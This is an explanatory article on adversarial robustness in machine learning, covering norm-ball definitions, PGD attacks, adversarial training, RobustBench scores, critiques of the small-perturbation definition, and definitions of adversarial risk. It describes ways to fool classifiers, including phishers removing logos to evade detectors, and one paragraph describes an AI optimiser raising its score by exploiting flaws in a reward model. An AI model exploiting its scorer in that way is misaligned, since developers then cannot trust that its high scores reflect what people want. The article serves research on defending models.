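# Broader definitions of adversarial robustness and general specifications of attacks

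## Adversarial examples and the small-perturbation definition of robustness

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to give correct answers on inputs designed to make it err. Research on it grew out of image recognition, where researchers found in 2013 that changes too small to see could make an accurate neural network mislabel a picture. Most work since then has assumed that the attacker starts from an ordinary image and may change it only within a small, fixed limit. Spammers, malware authors and people who try to talk a chatbot out of its rules face no such limit. A smaller body of research tries to define robustness against them too, using vocabulary taken mostly from the small-perturbation case.

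A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, x is a long row of numbers giving the brightness of each colour at each pixel. A neural network has adjustable parameters θ, which are set in training using a loss L(θ, x, y), which measures how badly the network does on input x when the correct label is y. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y, which is about 0.01 if that probability is 99% and about 4.6 if it is 1%. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves θ a little the other way.

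Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, held the trained network fixed and optimised the image. Given an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the shortest change r such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel value stayed between 0 and 1. The exact problem is hard, so they approximated it by using a standard optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the length of r and the loss on the label l. They found such a change for every sample on every network they studied. In their best-known figure, the network classifies a variety of unrelated photographs as "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065.

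They called these images adversarial examples. Random noise is far less effective. When Szegedy and colleagues added enough of it to make handwritten digits hardly readable, a classifier still got 51% of them right. Designed changes about one-sixteenth that size fooled the network they were built for every time. The term has since widened. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses it for any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles some other input. Under this definition, a perturbation (a change to a given starting input) is one of several ways to make an adversarial example.

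### Norms and the norm ball

Calling a perturbation small requires a measure of size, and researchers use four. For example, a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A faint change could move every number by 8/255, while a concentrated change could switch a single number from 0 to 1.

| Norm | What it measures | Every number moved by 8/255 | One number switched from 0 to 1 |
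|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | How many numbers change | 3,072 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 96.4 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 1.74 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest single change | 0.031 | 1 |

(Strictly, ℓ0 is a count and lacks one of the properties of a norm, but it is usually called one.) The faint change is about thirty times smaller than the concentrated one under ℓ∞, but larger under the other three norms. The choice of norm therefore determines which pictures count as close to the original, regardless of how they look to people.

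A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a distance ε of a starting input x. It is the simplest case of an attack space, a rule T that assigns to each input x the set T(x) of inputs the attacker may submit in its place:

T(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, every entry of x′ between 0 and 1 }

The most common choice for small colour images is p = ∞ with ε = 8/255. A common ℓ2 limit is 0.5, which rules out both changes in the table. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, moves each number by only about 2.3/255.

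### The attacker's problem and robust accuracy

Within the ball, the attacker looks for the input on which the model does worst:

maximise L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ in T(x)

If the model mislabels the x′ that comes out, the attack has succeeded. The defender's score follows from the same set. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define robust accuracy as the fraction of test points on which the classifier is right for every permitted perturbation:

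robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of test pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with f(x′) = yᵢ for all x′ in T(xᵢ)

Robust accuracy is hard to compute exactly because it requires the model to be right for all perturbations in a norm ball. The computation is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, and no known method scales to networks of useful size. Researchers instead report the share of test inputs on which the model stayed right against the strongest attack anyone found. This share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because the attack may miss perturbations that cause errors.

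### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The ℓ∞ version, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard, runs as follows.

1. Start at a random point x₀ inside the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, holding θ fixed.
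3. Move every number in the image by a step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project back: wherever a number has strayed more than ε from its original value, or out of the range from 0 to 1, set it to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times and submit the result.

In symbols, with Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

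An older method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one such step of size ε from x and stops.

The loss surface of a neural network has many separate peaks, so PGD might easily get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it found were far apart but nearly equal in height. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that a few isolated higher peaks might exist where gradient methods rarely land.

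Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Its aim is a nested problem, in which the defender picks the parameters that minimise the average of the attacker's maximum:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max of L(θ, x′, y) over x′ in T(x) ]

In each round, the trainer draws a batch of labelled images, runs PGD on each against the current network, and updates θ using the attacked images and their original labels. The attacks therefore change as the network does. Danskin's theorem guarantees that such updates reduce the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is found exactly. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss still fell steadily.

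Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into training, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the attack they used was too slow to run inside a training loop. FGSM is fast enough, but training with it fails at large ε because the network learns to handle only the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and remains defenceless against PGD. Network size also matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every input, although ordinary training would have made them usable classifiers.

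Their main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, with ε = 8/255. The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unattacked images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, its accuracy fell to 45.8%.

### What the attacker knows

PGD needs the network's parameters to compute the gradient, so it is a white-box attack, meaning one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model. In the black-box setting, the attacker does not know the model's internals but can submit inputs and see the labels it returns, sometimes only a limited number of times.

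A black-box attacker can also build adversarial examples on a substitute model, and these often fool the target too. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for one small network and fed them to another with a different architecture, which mislabelled 20.3% of them. Larger random noise caused no errors on the second network. The attack's success depends on the substitute. Against the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, seven steps of PGD left 50.0% accuracy with white-box access, 64.2% when the attacker used an independently trained copy with the same defence, and 86.0% when the copy had no defence. Testing only with the undefended copy would have made the attack look almost ineffective.

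### Weak attacks and inflated scores

A poor search can also overstate a model's robustness when the attack has white-box access, because the attack checks only the points it visits and can miss errors elsewhere. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one training method scores 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under a stronger suite of attacks, both at ε = 8/255.

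In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini described a worse case that had passed peer review at a leading security conference. When the defence's designers ran their own attack on it, its accuracy on the sampled images rose from 92% to 100%. Carlini reasoned that if increasing the loss made the model more accurate, decreasing it should make the model less accurate. He changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

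Researchers responded by standardising the attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up in 2020, runs every submitted model through AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous one. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the model output a chosen wrong label, and the fourth is a black-box search that uses no gradients. The benchmark excludes models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation at test time, because such models tend to make the standard attacks fail without being much more robust.

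AutoAttack sometimes misses errors, so RobustBench also records the lowest robust accuracy found by any attack tailored to the model. These corrections can reverse an apparent improvement. One entry added a component to an existing network and appeared to raise its robust accuracy from 66.56% to 71.28%, but adversarial examples made for the original network reduced the new one's accuracy to 64.20%. By contrast, a network from Mądry and colleagues' work still has 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, close to their original figure.

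Attacks give only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, while certificates give a lower bound. A certificate is a proof that the model's prediction stays the same across a stated set of inputs, usually obtained by bounding how much the network's outputs can change over that set. If the prediction is also correct, no attack within the set can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. The two bounds can be close. For one small network on the CIFAR-10 list, 32.24% of the test images are certified and 32.64% are still classified correctly under AutoAttack, so the robust accuracy lies between those figures. The same network classifies only 44.73% of unattacked images correctly. For networks trained without certification in mind, the certified bound is often far below the bound from attacks.

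### Why the norm ball became standard, and current scores

The small-perturbation definition specifies the whole attack space with two parameters, p and ε. Projecting onto an ℓ∞ ball only requires clipping numbers, so PGD can search the ball quickly enough to run inside training. Researchers pick ε small enough that the correct label should stay the same, so no human has to inspect the attacked images. Once p and ε are fixed, every model gets one comparable number. Researchers also kept using these norms out of habit. RobustBench began with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 because they were already the most studied settings. Few of the people involved thought small perturbations covered the whole problem. Mądry and colleagues listed richer notions of visual similarity as future work, and Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations "necessary but not sufficient".

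The table shows the leading entry on each of four RobustBench lists in 2026. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ and CIFAR-100 scores come from the leaderboard, and the scores for the other two lists come from a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. The averages come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which surveyed all four lists in July.

| Images and attack size | Leading model | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Average robust accuracy on the list |
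|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 53.44% (98 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 95.54% | 84.97% | 76.36% (20 models) |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.12% (38 models) |
| ImageNet (larger photographs), ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L (2023) | 78.62% | 59.68% | 46.69% (30 models) |

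An undefended network scores 94.78% on unattacked CIFAR-10 images and 0% under attack, so adversarial training has achieved a good deal. It also lowers accuracy on unattacked images. Bunzel compared each defended model with an undefended one of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on the first list and 17.5 on CIFAR-100.

Progress on the first list has been slow since 2020, when the best entry stood at 65.87%. The current leader, from Bartoldson and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), reached the top with a very large network and 300 million synthetic training images. Bunzel found no model on that list from after 2024. Researchers still use the test, though. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) uses the same ε and AutoAttack, and reaches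 50.45% with a small network and a form of adversarial training that needs little compute. Larger scale would probably improve robustness further, but not to 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the trend on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, partly because people also misclassify some of the attacked images.

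## The argument that the small-perturbation definition is too narrow

Gilmer and colleagues made the fullest case against the norm ball in 2018. They counted well over fifty papers that tested defences under the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it by at most ε. Their argument, with later additions by other researchers, rests on three premises: real attackers seldom have to keep their changes small, distance in a norm does not match how different images look to people, and a model that becomes robust inside the ball may be no more robust outside it.

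### Attackers seldom need small changes

Papers on small perturbations often use the example of a self-driving car and a stop sign. The attacker alters the sign so slightly that people can still read it but the car's classifier misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who wants a crash can knock the sign over instead. This fools the classifier every time, in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Covering the sign with a bag would also work. Carmakers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because wind blows signs down and some junctions that need a sign were never given one.

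Other standard examples are little more convincing. A forger could alter a cheque so that a bank's software reads a larger sum, but the bank will reverse the payment sooner if the picture of the cheque shows a different amount, so traditional forgery may well pay better. If a driver makes a traffic camera misread a number plate, a person will look at the photograph, whereas a spray that overexposes the plate stops both software and people from reading it. Someone trying to get past both a face-recognition gate and a guard would want a disguise that fools the guard too.

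Attackers who have a reason to fool a classifier usually have a lot of freedom in choosing their input. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will tolerate it. Spammers compose their images from scratch. Malware authors can write any program that still does its job. All of them must preserve something (the match, the advertisement, the working program), but they do not need to stay close to a particular starting input.

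Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers' options into five classes, ranging from undetectable changes to complete freedom. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. Subtle changes often help an attacker by offering deniability and delaying discovery, but an attacker who cannot succeed with them can make a larger change or start from a different image.

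These were thought experiments, and their designers called them sketches. Evidence about real attackers has accumulated since.

### How attackers behave in practice

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given low priority to defences against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. This is weak evidence by itself, because a successful attack that goes unnoticed might never be reported. Catalogues of known attacks have the opposite problem of overcounting real attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases and separates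 out those that academics staged without malice and those in which the attack would not have served the attacker's goals.

Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing sites, which imitate a known brand's pages to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that have been known for decades. In a talk on the paper, they answered the question in their title with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

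In a much larger later study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 451,000 real phishing pages and inspected 1,000 that each detector had missed. For the four detectors that work by recognising logos, visible changes such as a missing, recoloured or repositioned logo accounted for between 35% and 76% of the misses. The other missed pages had logos that looked like the originals. Ji and colleagues saw possible signs of subtle manipulation in some of these, partly because their similarity scores fell just below the detectors' thresholds. These scores are weak evidence, since a page whose logo scores above the threshold would not normally be missed, and "just below" meant anything from 0.60 to 0.83 for two of the detectors. The count of visible changes may also overstate deliberate evasion,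 because it includes outdated logos, up to 19% of the misses for one detector, which phishers may have copied without intending to evade detection.

Their experiment gives a cleaner comparison. They altered the logos on the pages of 110 brands, paired the pages with fake web addresses, and ran the detectors again. The results for one detector, Phishpedia, were as follows.

| Change to the logo | Pages flagged as phishing |
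|---|---|
| None | 67.7% |
| PGD perturbation | 58.3% |
| New colours | 17.9% |
| Logo removed | 11.4% |

A phisher with a basic image editor would have done far better than one running PGD.

Whether attackers compute gradients is easy to confuse with whether they make small changes, but the first concerns the attack procedure (the algorithm that searches for an input that causes an error) and the second concerns the attack space. An attacker could search a norm ball by trial and error, or use gradients to design a conspicuous sticker. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could modify malware by trial and error, making random changes and keeping whichever works best.

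Much of the survey evidence concerns only how attacks are carried out. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who build AI systems what outsiders could access. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, as a white-box attack requires. The figure rose to 34.6% when access to the model was not required. Eight of the eleven black-box attacks they compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents reported a query limit in that range, though such attacks also work on the roughly 24% of systems that allow more. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still calls gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detection systems, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no real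 intruder is known to have used them. These findings suggest that researchers often assume the attacker knows too much, but they don't show how large the attacker's changes are.

The phishing studies do address perturbation size, and they support the first premise, but only for attackers facing present defences. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that an attacker picks the easiest method that works, and removing a logo is very easy. If detectors learned to handle missing logos, some phishers might turn to subtler methods. Even so, the studies are enough to show that the norm ball does not describe current attackers.

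### Distance in a norm and what people see

A person would hardly notice if a photograph moved sideways by one pixel, but Gilmer and colleagues observe that for most images this is a large perturbation in any norm. An extreme example is a 32 × 32 colour image of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. Moving it by one pixel swaps the black and white stripes, so all 3,072 numbers change by 1. The ℓ2 distance is √3,072, or about 55, compared with the usual limit of 0.5. No two images of this size can be further apart, yet both look like the same set of stripes.

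An obvious change can also have the same ℓ2 distance as a subtle one. Raising every number in a dark picture by 0.1 makes it look slightly brighter, while turning ten black pixels white leaves ten white dots, yet both changes have an ℓ2 distance of about 5.5. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a well-known set of photographs that are all equally far from an original in ℓ2 distance but differ dramatically in how much they look like it. Increasing ε therefore does not fix the definition, because a larger ball includes many obvious changes along with some additional subtle ones, and still excludes the shifted image.

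What people notice also depends on what they are looking for. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed phishing and genuine pages to 470 people. Added typos made phishing pages significantly easier to spot, but people tended to overlook a new background image, even though it changes far more of the screen. A formula that only adds up pixel differences could not reproduce these judgements. The participants knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than they would be at home.

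The second premise has less force when ε is very small. Gilmer and colleagues accept that inputs with sufficiently small perturbations are indistinguishable from the original, whatever the norm. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that the inputs in a small ball look like the original, but the ball contains few of the inputs that do.

### Robustness inside the ball and outside it

Adversarial training cut one image classifier's accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. It also made the classifier worse at handling reduced contrast and noise that varies slowly across the picture, though it helped against finer-grained noise. A plausible explanation is that the training made the network rely less on fine detail, which small perturbations can easily corrupt, and more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog washes out.

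Fog does not come from an attacker, so this result alone does not show that an adversary would benefit. Gilmer and colleagues directly attacked the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. Many researchers had tried and failed to break this defence within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues let the attack change the background in any way, but not the digit or a narrow margin around it. Accuracy fell to 0%, although people could still read the digits. A cruder attack, which used no information about the network, drew a line across the image at a random angle and typically found an error within about six tries. The background changes were so large that a ball big enough to contain them would also have contained images of other digits, so training with a larger ε could not have solved the problem.

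Adversarial training can even help an attacker who simply submits ordinary photographs until the model gets one wrong, a method Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Adversarially trained models usually make more mistakes on unaltered images, so this attack works better against them. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that a defence that raises the error rate on unaltered images should be assumed to make a system less secure.

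One of the paper's own authors, Ian Goodfellow, disagreed. In Goodfellow's view, what matters for security is whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them, and reuse them on other models. FGSM produces a single image for each starting image, a vanishingly small part of the space of possible inputs, but an undefended model gets most of these images wrong. Which model is better then depends on how often attackers turn up. If they supply a share q of the inputs,

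expected accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy without attack + q × robust accuracy

For one defence from 2018, the paper gives a break-even point of 7.1%, the share of attacks below which the undefended model was the better choice. Defences have since improved, and on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard scores, the break-even point for the current ℓ∞ leader is about 1.5%. But this calculation assumes that every attacker stays inside the ball, which the first premise denies.

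The third premise is only that robustness *need not* carry over, which the fog and background results establish. Robustness sometimes does carry over, as the improvement against fine noise shows. How much carries over depends on the attack, and researchers have since built benchmarks to measure it.

### The norm ball as a test problem

Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm ball as a toy problem. The three wanted a problem that made evaluation easy, and hoped its solution would work elsewhere. Evaluation is easier inside a small ball because nobody has to label the attacked images, as someone must when the changes are larger.

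There is also a case for studying the most powerful attacks available. In a forum post on safety research, Hendrycks and a co-author note that gradient attacks on images were already extremely strong when attacks on text were still fairly weak. Researchers could therefore use images to study more directly how to defend against a powerful optimiser, whatever it might later be optimising.

The best argument for the ball is a matter of logic. Suppose that one attack space T lies inside a larger one, T′. A model that is right on everything in T′(x) is also right on everything in T(x), so

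if T(x) ⊆ T′(x) for every x, then robust accuracy on T′ ≤ robust accuracy on T

A model that fails against an attacker restricted to the small-perturbation ball must fail at least as often against one who also has other options. Even the leading network on the main CIFAR-10 list fails on more than a quarter of the images against the restricted attacker, and it cannot do better against the stronger one. None of the three premises undermines this argument, which justifies using the ball as a quick way to rule models out.

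This argument has two limits. First, it applies only if the attacker's larger space of options contains the ball, and many attackers have different options rather than more of them. Someone with a few stickers cannot adjust every pixel of a camera's image by 3%, and a malware author cannot set a detector's inputs to arbitrary values, because the program still has to run. A model's failure inside the ball does not prove that such attackers can succeed. Second, the inequality holds in only one direction, so a model can score high inside the ball and zero outside it, as the MNIST network did. The hope that solutions would carry over had also not been met by 2018. Gilmer and colleagues observed that the most successful defences essentially trained on the test metric and seemed not to work against other kinds of attack.

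Another defence of small-perturbation research doesn't rely on security. Gilmer and colleagues wrote that mistakes found by an optimiser are "still just errors and are worth removing if possible", and suggested presenting the research as a contribution to machine learning. Goodfellow added that such basic research might later help with security. On this view, how real attackers behave doesn't matter, so the first premise is irrelevant. The third becomes more important, because a method meant to produce better classifiers has to be judged on ordinary and foggy photographs too. Adversarial training does poorly on these, although researchers may still learn a good deal from it about how networks fail.

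### The call for broader definitions

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) took a position between the critics and the defenders. They granted that simplified problems help drive progress, but warned against focusing too heavily on any one of them and urged researchers "to focus on broader robustness definitions". In particular, they asked for work on attacks that people can see and attacks whose specifications are not known beforehand.

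Critics of the small-perturbation definition drew their reasons from systems that already had adversaries. A malicious program does not have to resemble a harmless one, because the attack succeeds if the detector misses it. Someone trying to get a copied image past a copyright filter can rotate it or apply a distortion the filter's designers did not anticipate. The critics also wanted more realistic assumptions about access and defence. For example, an attacker may only be able to query a model, a car can check the images from its several cameras against each other, and a defence could adapt while in use.

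Hendrycks later gave another reason, which involves no human attacker. Developers may train one AI system to score how well an outcome matches human values, and a second system to get the highest score it can. The second system then acts as an adversary to the first, because it can raise its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what people want. It is not limited to small changes to a particular starting input. In the talk *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks (2023) concluded more generally that models should withstand "any sort of optimization pressure", whether or not it fits a specified type of attack.

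Of the two requests in the 2021 paper, covering visible attacks is much easier than covering unspecified ones. For a visible attack, researchers replace the norm ball with another set T(x), such as all rotations of an image, and compute robust accuracy as before. Robust accuracy is undefined for an attack that nobody has specified, because there is no T(x). As a practical substitute, Gilmer and colleagues had suggested keeping some families of changes out of training and using them only for testing. This measures how well a defence handles attacks its designers did not prepare for, but the testers still have to think of those attacks.

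## Keeping the prediction stable and keeping it correct

RobustBench computes robust accuracy by comparing the model's answer on an altered image with the correct label of the original. This is reasonable when ε is too small for the correct label to change. But an attacker with more freedom can redraw a 3 as a 5, and a model that still answers "3" would then count as robust. A definition that covers larger changes must specify what counts as an error on the altered input.

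### Three definitions of adversarial risk

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions in use into three types in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. All three define the adversarial risk of a model f as the probability that a random input x has an altered version x′ in T(x) on which the attack succeeds. They differ in what they compare the answer f(x′) with. In the table, c is the true labelling, which gives the correct answer for every input.

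| Name | The attack succeeds if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-change risk | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | The model's answer changes |
| Corrupted-instance risk | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | The answer differs from the correct label of the starting input |
| Error-region risk | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The answer is wrong for the altered input itself |

Robust accuracy is 1 minus the corrupted-instance risk. This risk is a good measure for tasks such as reading a smudged postcode, where the goal is to recover what the sender wrote. It suits security less well, because a malware detector has to classify the program it receives, regardless of which program the attacker started from.

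If the correct label is the same everywhere in T(x), corrupted-instance risk and error-region risk are equal. If the model is also right on every unaltered input, prediction-change risk equals them too. Diochnos and colleagues accept that both conditions hold in some natural cases, such as images that people cannot tell apart, but not in general.

Prediction-change risk does not depend on the correct answer, so a model can keep it low while being consistently wrong. Merkli, Bielik and colleagues, in *Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy*, report that robustly trained models are often stable and wrong on the same inputs, which gives a false sense of safety. Corrupted-instance risk uses the original label, even if that label no longer applies after the input is changed. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, therefore describe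 robust accuracy as a measure of "stability rather than correctness", and propose judging a change by how far it moves the input towards another class.

### A worked example

Let x be uniform on the interval from −1 to 1. The correct label is positive if x is at least 0 and negative otherwise, and the attacker may move x by at most 0.3. The table compares three models.

| Model | Error without attack | Prediction-change risk | Corrupted-instance risk | Error-region risk |
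|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless, with its threshold at 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Threshold at 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Always answers "positive" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The flawless model changes its answer at 0, so an attacker can change the answer for any x between −0.3 and 0.3. The inputs span an interval of length 2, so the model's prediction-change risk is 0.6/2 = 0.30. Its error-region risk is 0 because it is right to change its answer at 0. The second model is wrong between 0 and 0.1. An attacker can push x into that range from anywhere between −0.3 and 0.4, so its error-region risk is 0.7/2 = 0.35. The two models have the same prediction-change risk and the same corrupted-instance risk, and differ only in error-region risk. The model that always answers "positive" is useless, but it has the lowest prediction-change risk of the three.

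Diochnos and colleagues found larger gaps in simple rules about strings of bits. Suppose a string is truly positive when its first two bits are both 1, but the model also requires the next eighteen to be 1. In a random string, about ten of the twenty bits the model checks are 0, and an attacker has to flip all of them to change its answer. But flipping at most two bits makes the string truly positive, and the model will almost certainly still answer "negative". On average, the attacker needs only about one flip to cause an error. The model looks very stable because its rule is too strict. FIND-S, a classic learning algorithm, often produces such overlong rules.

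Error-region risk can be high even when errors are rare. In the threshold example, a 5% error rate became a 35% risk. The effect is stronger when inputs have many dimensions. For uniformly random strings of n bits, Diochnos and colleagues proved that any classifier with a 1% error rate reaches a risk of 50% once the attacker may flip about 1.17√n bits, or 117 bits out of 10,000. The theorem shows that a model may have to be almost perfect before this risk becomes small, though it does not cover images, whose pixels are far from random.

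### When the correct label changes and the answer does not

An attacker can reach the same error from either side. The model with its threshold at 0.1 wrongly answers "negative" at 0.05. If the attacker moves an input there from 0.3, the model's answer changes although the correct label stays positive, so the model is too sensitive. If the input starts at −0.1 instead, the correct label changes to positive but the model still answers "negative", so it is not sensitive enough.

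Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, named inputs of the latter kind invariance-based adversarial examples. They built an image classifier that can run in reverse. Its last layer holds the 1,000 class scores that determine its answer and many other numbers that don't affect the answer. They combined the class scores from one photograph with the other numbers from a second, then ran the network in reverse to get a new image. This image looked like the second photograph but received exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The network was about as accurate as some common classifiers of the time, and a gradient-based version of the attack also worked on one of those.

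If changes can be of any size, the two kinds of error are the same set of inputs, described from different starting points. With a size limit, the two sets can differ. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and three co-authors studied a classifier that distinguished points on two spheres, one inside the other, without access to 10 of the 500 coordinates. It was nearly 100% accurate on test points. Attacks that change the classifier's answer worked only from the outer sphere, while attacks that change the correct label worked only from the inner one. Testing with just one kind of attack would have made half the inputs appear safe.

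### Why a ball of the wrong size forces an error

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explained why robustness within a norm ball cannot prevent both errors. For an input x with correct label y, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different correct label:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : c(x + Δ) is a label other than y }

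Suppose that another input with label y lies further from x than ε*(x). This is usual for images, because distance in a norm does not match how similar images look to people. If the defender's ε is smaller than ε*(x), that input is outside the ball, and the model may still get it wrong. If ε is larger than ε*(x), the ball contains an input with a different correct label. A model that gives the same answer throughout the ball, and so counts as robust by the usual measure, must then be wrong somewhere in it.

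In an example by Tramèr and colleagues, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19 replaces the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. A model whose prediction stays the same under all changes of that size will label the pineapple a goldfinch, but a model that is robust only to smaller changes may misclassify an image after imperceptible noise of size 19 is added.

A better distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect one is as hard to find as a perfect classifier. A distance is perfect in their sense if, for every input x, all inputs with the same correct label are closer to x than any input with a different one. With such a distance, a programmer could store one example of each class and label every new input correctly by finding its nearest example. This requirement is very strict, since each picture of a cat must be closer to every other picture of a cat than to any picture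 of a dog. The proof therefore does not rule out distances that are imperfect but much better than a norm.

### Experiments on handwritten digits

To see whether real models make these errors, Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST, the only image collection on which researchers had made models robust to large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, their program slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits, then searched them for a close match. It then altered the test digit to look more like the match. In the ℓ0 version, it changed only the groups of pixels that mattered, and successful attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. In the ℓ∞ version, it moved every pixel towards the match by up to ε. The program did not use the models under test. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit on changes.

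Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label.

| Attack | Share of images that people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The robust models did worse than an undefended one on the images whose human label had changed. The table shows how often each model's prediction matched the new human label on these images.

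| Model | ℓ0 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained with PGD, ε = 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The PGD-trained network was built to resist only ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, so the middle column is the fair test of it. That column includes few images because only about a fifth of the automated attacks at ε = 0.3 succeeded. Binary-ABS, a defence that first turns every pixel fully black or white, shows how the failure arises. Doing so removes most small perturbations, but it can also make a 1 and a faintly drawn 4 identical. By the usual measure, Binary-ABS has 60% robust accuracy at ε = 0.4.

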